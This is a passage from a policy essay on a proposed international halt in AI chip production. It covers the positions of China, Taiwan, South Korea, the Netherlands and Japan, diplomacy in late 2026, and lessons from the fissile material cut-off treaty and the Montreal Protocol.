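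China's record with treaties is also less encouraging than Knaan Harpaz suggests. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power in 1992, 28 years after its first nuclear test. It signed the ban on nuclear tests in September 1996, less than two months after its last test. In both cases, China accepted limits after it had what it wanted, but it does not yet have the AI chips it wants.

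A more equal deal might change Beijing's answer. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 14 million and China 2 million, based on the shares above. China would need 5 million more to reach half the American total, which would take Huawei nearly six years to produce at its 2026 rate. The United States could reach the same ratio by switching off 10 million under inspection. Congress would find either offer very hard to accept, and a president who rejects any slowdown would not make either.

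Knaan Harpaz says the United States might have to consider confronting China, even militarily, if China refused a halt and raced ahead alone. This weakens the claim that a halt is worth trying whatever China does, because a policy meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe would have to account for the risk of war between two nuclear powers.

### The countries that would have to close the factories

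**Taiwan** would give up the most and have the least say in the terms. A halt that let TSMC keep making phone and car processors would preserve some of the protection that many Taiwanese think their fabs provide against China, but Taiwan would still have to trust an agreement negotiated by the United States and China. Trump told Xi at their November meeting that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). A Taiwanese government could reasonably suspect that idling its fabs was part of a larger deal against Taiwan's interests.

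The threat to South Korea would be less existential, but its financial losses might be larger. SK Hynix and Samsung could return to making ordinary memory, but other memory makers could do the same, and the two companies would face growing competition from the Chinese company CXMT. The South Korean government would want price guarantees or compensation, and inspections of CXMT as strict as those its own companies faced.

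The Netherlands would lose less relative to the size of its economy. All the standard EUV machines ASML expects to be able to make in 2027 would sell for about €20 billion at 2025 prices, less than 2 per cent of Dutch GDP. Some of those machines would go to fabs that make phone chips, so the loss might be smaller. The Dutch have already restricted sales to China under American pressure, but ASML could still sell to everyone else, whereas a halt would reduce demand everywhere.

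Japan depends less on AI chips than Taiwan or South Korea does, but its companies supply machines, wafers and mask blanks to all the main producers. Its government has promised the chipmaker Rapidus large subsidies. Japan would be asked to give up an industry it has only just paid to revive, although Rapidus could still make chips below the threshold.

The United States could put heavy pressure on all four governments. Their fabs and toolmakers use American software and parts, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection. Pressure might get a halt started, but it would be an unreliable way to sustain one for decades, because each new American president could withdraw it.

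### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had publicly backed a halt in chip production by early December 2026. The best-known American proposals for a moratorium come from individual members of Congress and concern data centres.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier development in September, Trump quickly rejected the idea on the ground that America must stay ahead of China. Xi did not offer a slowdown either, and used the BRICS summit of emerging economies in New Delhi the same weekend to promote a Chinese-led network for open-source AI in developing countries. Amodei conceded that a limit both countries could verify might be unachievable.

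Later that month, the two presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The stated purpose of the US chip rule announced on 16 November, however, is to make it harder for companies from rival countries to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

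Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump acknowledged that AI has harmful elements, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, a commitment that does not require either country to give up any chips.

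Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Regular meetings make an agreement on AI easier to imagine than it was a year earlier. But so far, Xi's support for human control does not appear to extend to limiting China's chip industry, and American officials treat chips as a source of advantage.

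Britain has suggested the broadest new agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations should agree to keep humans in control of AI, and that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The topics his office lists for the compact are human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but not production limits. The compact could still help a future halt if it created independent inspectors whom both America and China trusted.

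### The treaty to stop making material for bombs

The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty has the same basic design as a chip production halt. It would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons but let countries keep the weapons they have. Diplomats have worked on the proposal for more than thirty years, and countries have never agreed on what to do about existing stocks of material.

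Bill Clinton proposed such a ban in September 1993, and the UN General Assembly supported it without a vote that December. Negotiations went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members and decides by consensus. In 1995 a Canadian diplomat, Gerald Shannon, found wording for a mandate that everyone could accept. The mandate called for a ban that outsiders could verify and left members free to raise the question of existing stocks later.

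**How inspectors would verify it.** A limited number of specialised plants enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium. Under the simpler of the two main plans, the IAEA would seal and revisit closed plants, monitor those still making fuel for power stations, and track all new material from those plants. It already does this in countries without nuclear weapons, so only the nine nuclear-armed countries would face major new inspections. The more ambitious plan would also cover nearly all of those countries' civilian nuclear sites.

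Inspectors would have good tools for finding secret production of nuclear material. A cloth wiped over a surface can pick up microscopic particles of highly enriched uranium, and reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect in the air. A laboratory can also estimate how long ago plutonium was separated by measuring its americium, which reprocessing removes and which then builds up again as one form of plutonium decays. This would help inspectors distinguish old, legal material from new, illegal material. A chip has no comparable physical record of its age. An H100 made during a halt would be almost identical to one made before it, and a cheat could forge the date on the package.

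Submarine fuel is the main gap in the treaty. The American and British navies fuel their reactors with uranium enriched enough for bombs, and they do not want inspectors to study the fuel. Most versions of the treaty would therefore let countries keep producing this uranium for naval reactors, with some way of checking that none of it went into weapons. Negotiators of a chip moratorium would face the same problem with military processors.

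**Why talks failed.** The conference set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, but it met for only a few weeks. China then insisted for several years on parallel talks about weapons in space. In 2004 the Bush administration decided that nobody could verify the treaty effectively, and in 2006 it proposed a version with no international inspections. Barack Obama reversed this position in 2009, and that May the conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations. Pakistan has kept those negotiations from starting ever since.

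Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would make its disadvantage permanent. India has several tonnes of plutonium outside international inspection, most of it intended for civilian reactors but potentially usable in weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers allowed India to import uranium for its power stations, which freed more of its own uranium for bombs. Pakistan wants any treaty to cover existing stocks as well, while India and the five older nuclear powers have mostly wanted to exclude them.

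China would have the same grievance under a chip halt, and it could block an agreement more effectively than Pakistan has. A chip halt would achieve little without China, whereas the fissile material treaty could be useful without Pakistan because India, Russia and the United States could still stop production. So if negotiators postponed the question of existing chips to make a halt easier to sign, China might refuse to sign it.

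Most of the older nuclear powers stopped producing fissile material for weapons without a treaty. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and closed its last plutonium production reactor in 1988. Britain announced a halt in 1995 and France in 1996, and France later dismantled its plants. China seems to have stopped by about 1990, but it never formally promised to, and American officials now suspect that its new fast reactors could supply plutonium for a larger arsenal. India, Pakistan and North Korea have continued producing fissile material for weapons, and Israel may have.

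Russia stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1994, but kept three production reactors running because two Siberian cities relied on them for heat. It closed the last one in 2010, after the United States had helped pay for coal-fired plants to replace them. Under a 1997 agreement, the two countries also inspected each other's closed reactors. This is a useful precedent for paying a rival to stop production and then checking the result, but closing the reactors took 16 years even though Russia no longer needed them for weapons.

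These countries stopped because they had more than enough fissile material. The world still has around 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 140 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. The plutonium alone would be enough for 17,500 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Another tonne would have added almost nothing to American or Russian security. Demand for AI chips shows no such limit at present. SK Hynix says that its customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply. This is the most important difference between fissile material and chips, and it is a reason to doubt that countries would voluntarily halt chip production.

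Two other differences partly favour a chip halt. The main form of plutonium in bombs has a half-life of 24,000 years, so Pakistan's disadvantage would last indefinitely, while most of today's AI chips would wear out within ten or fifteen years. The second difference is that governments own nearly all production of bomb material, so no company loses customers when it ends. Chipmakers would lobby hard against a halt, but a government could pay them to accept it, which would be difficult to do with a rival country's military leaders.

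### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which ended most production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of a successful worldwide production ban. It limited the manufacture of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and let people keep using refrigerators that already contained them. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and received money from a common fund. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out expensive. Every country eventually joined.

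Negotiators could copy all these features. A longer timetable for China might answer part of its complaint about a freeze. But it might also let China overtake the United States, which would be a much bigger concession than the few more refrigerators that extra years for CFCs allowed.

The comparison fails mainly because CFCs had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, supported a phase-out once it expected to sell replacements, and customers could still buy refrigerators that worked. An equally capable substitute for an AI chip would be just as dangerous, so a halt has to deprive buyers of the capability they want. The CFC market was also far smaller. The world made about a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s, worth perhaps $2 billion at the time, while Nvidia's data-centre business earns that much in revenue in less than two days.

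CFC violations are also easier to detect, because other countries can measure the gases in the air without the emitting country's permission. In 2018, scientists reported that atmospheric levels of one banned type, CFC-11, were falling more slowly than expected. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the extra gas to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again by 2019. Secret chip production can't be measured this way, so a chip agreement would need inspectors inside the factories of countries with strong reasons to keep them out.
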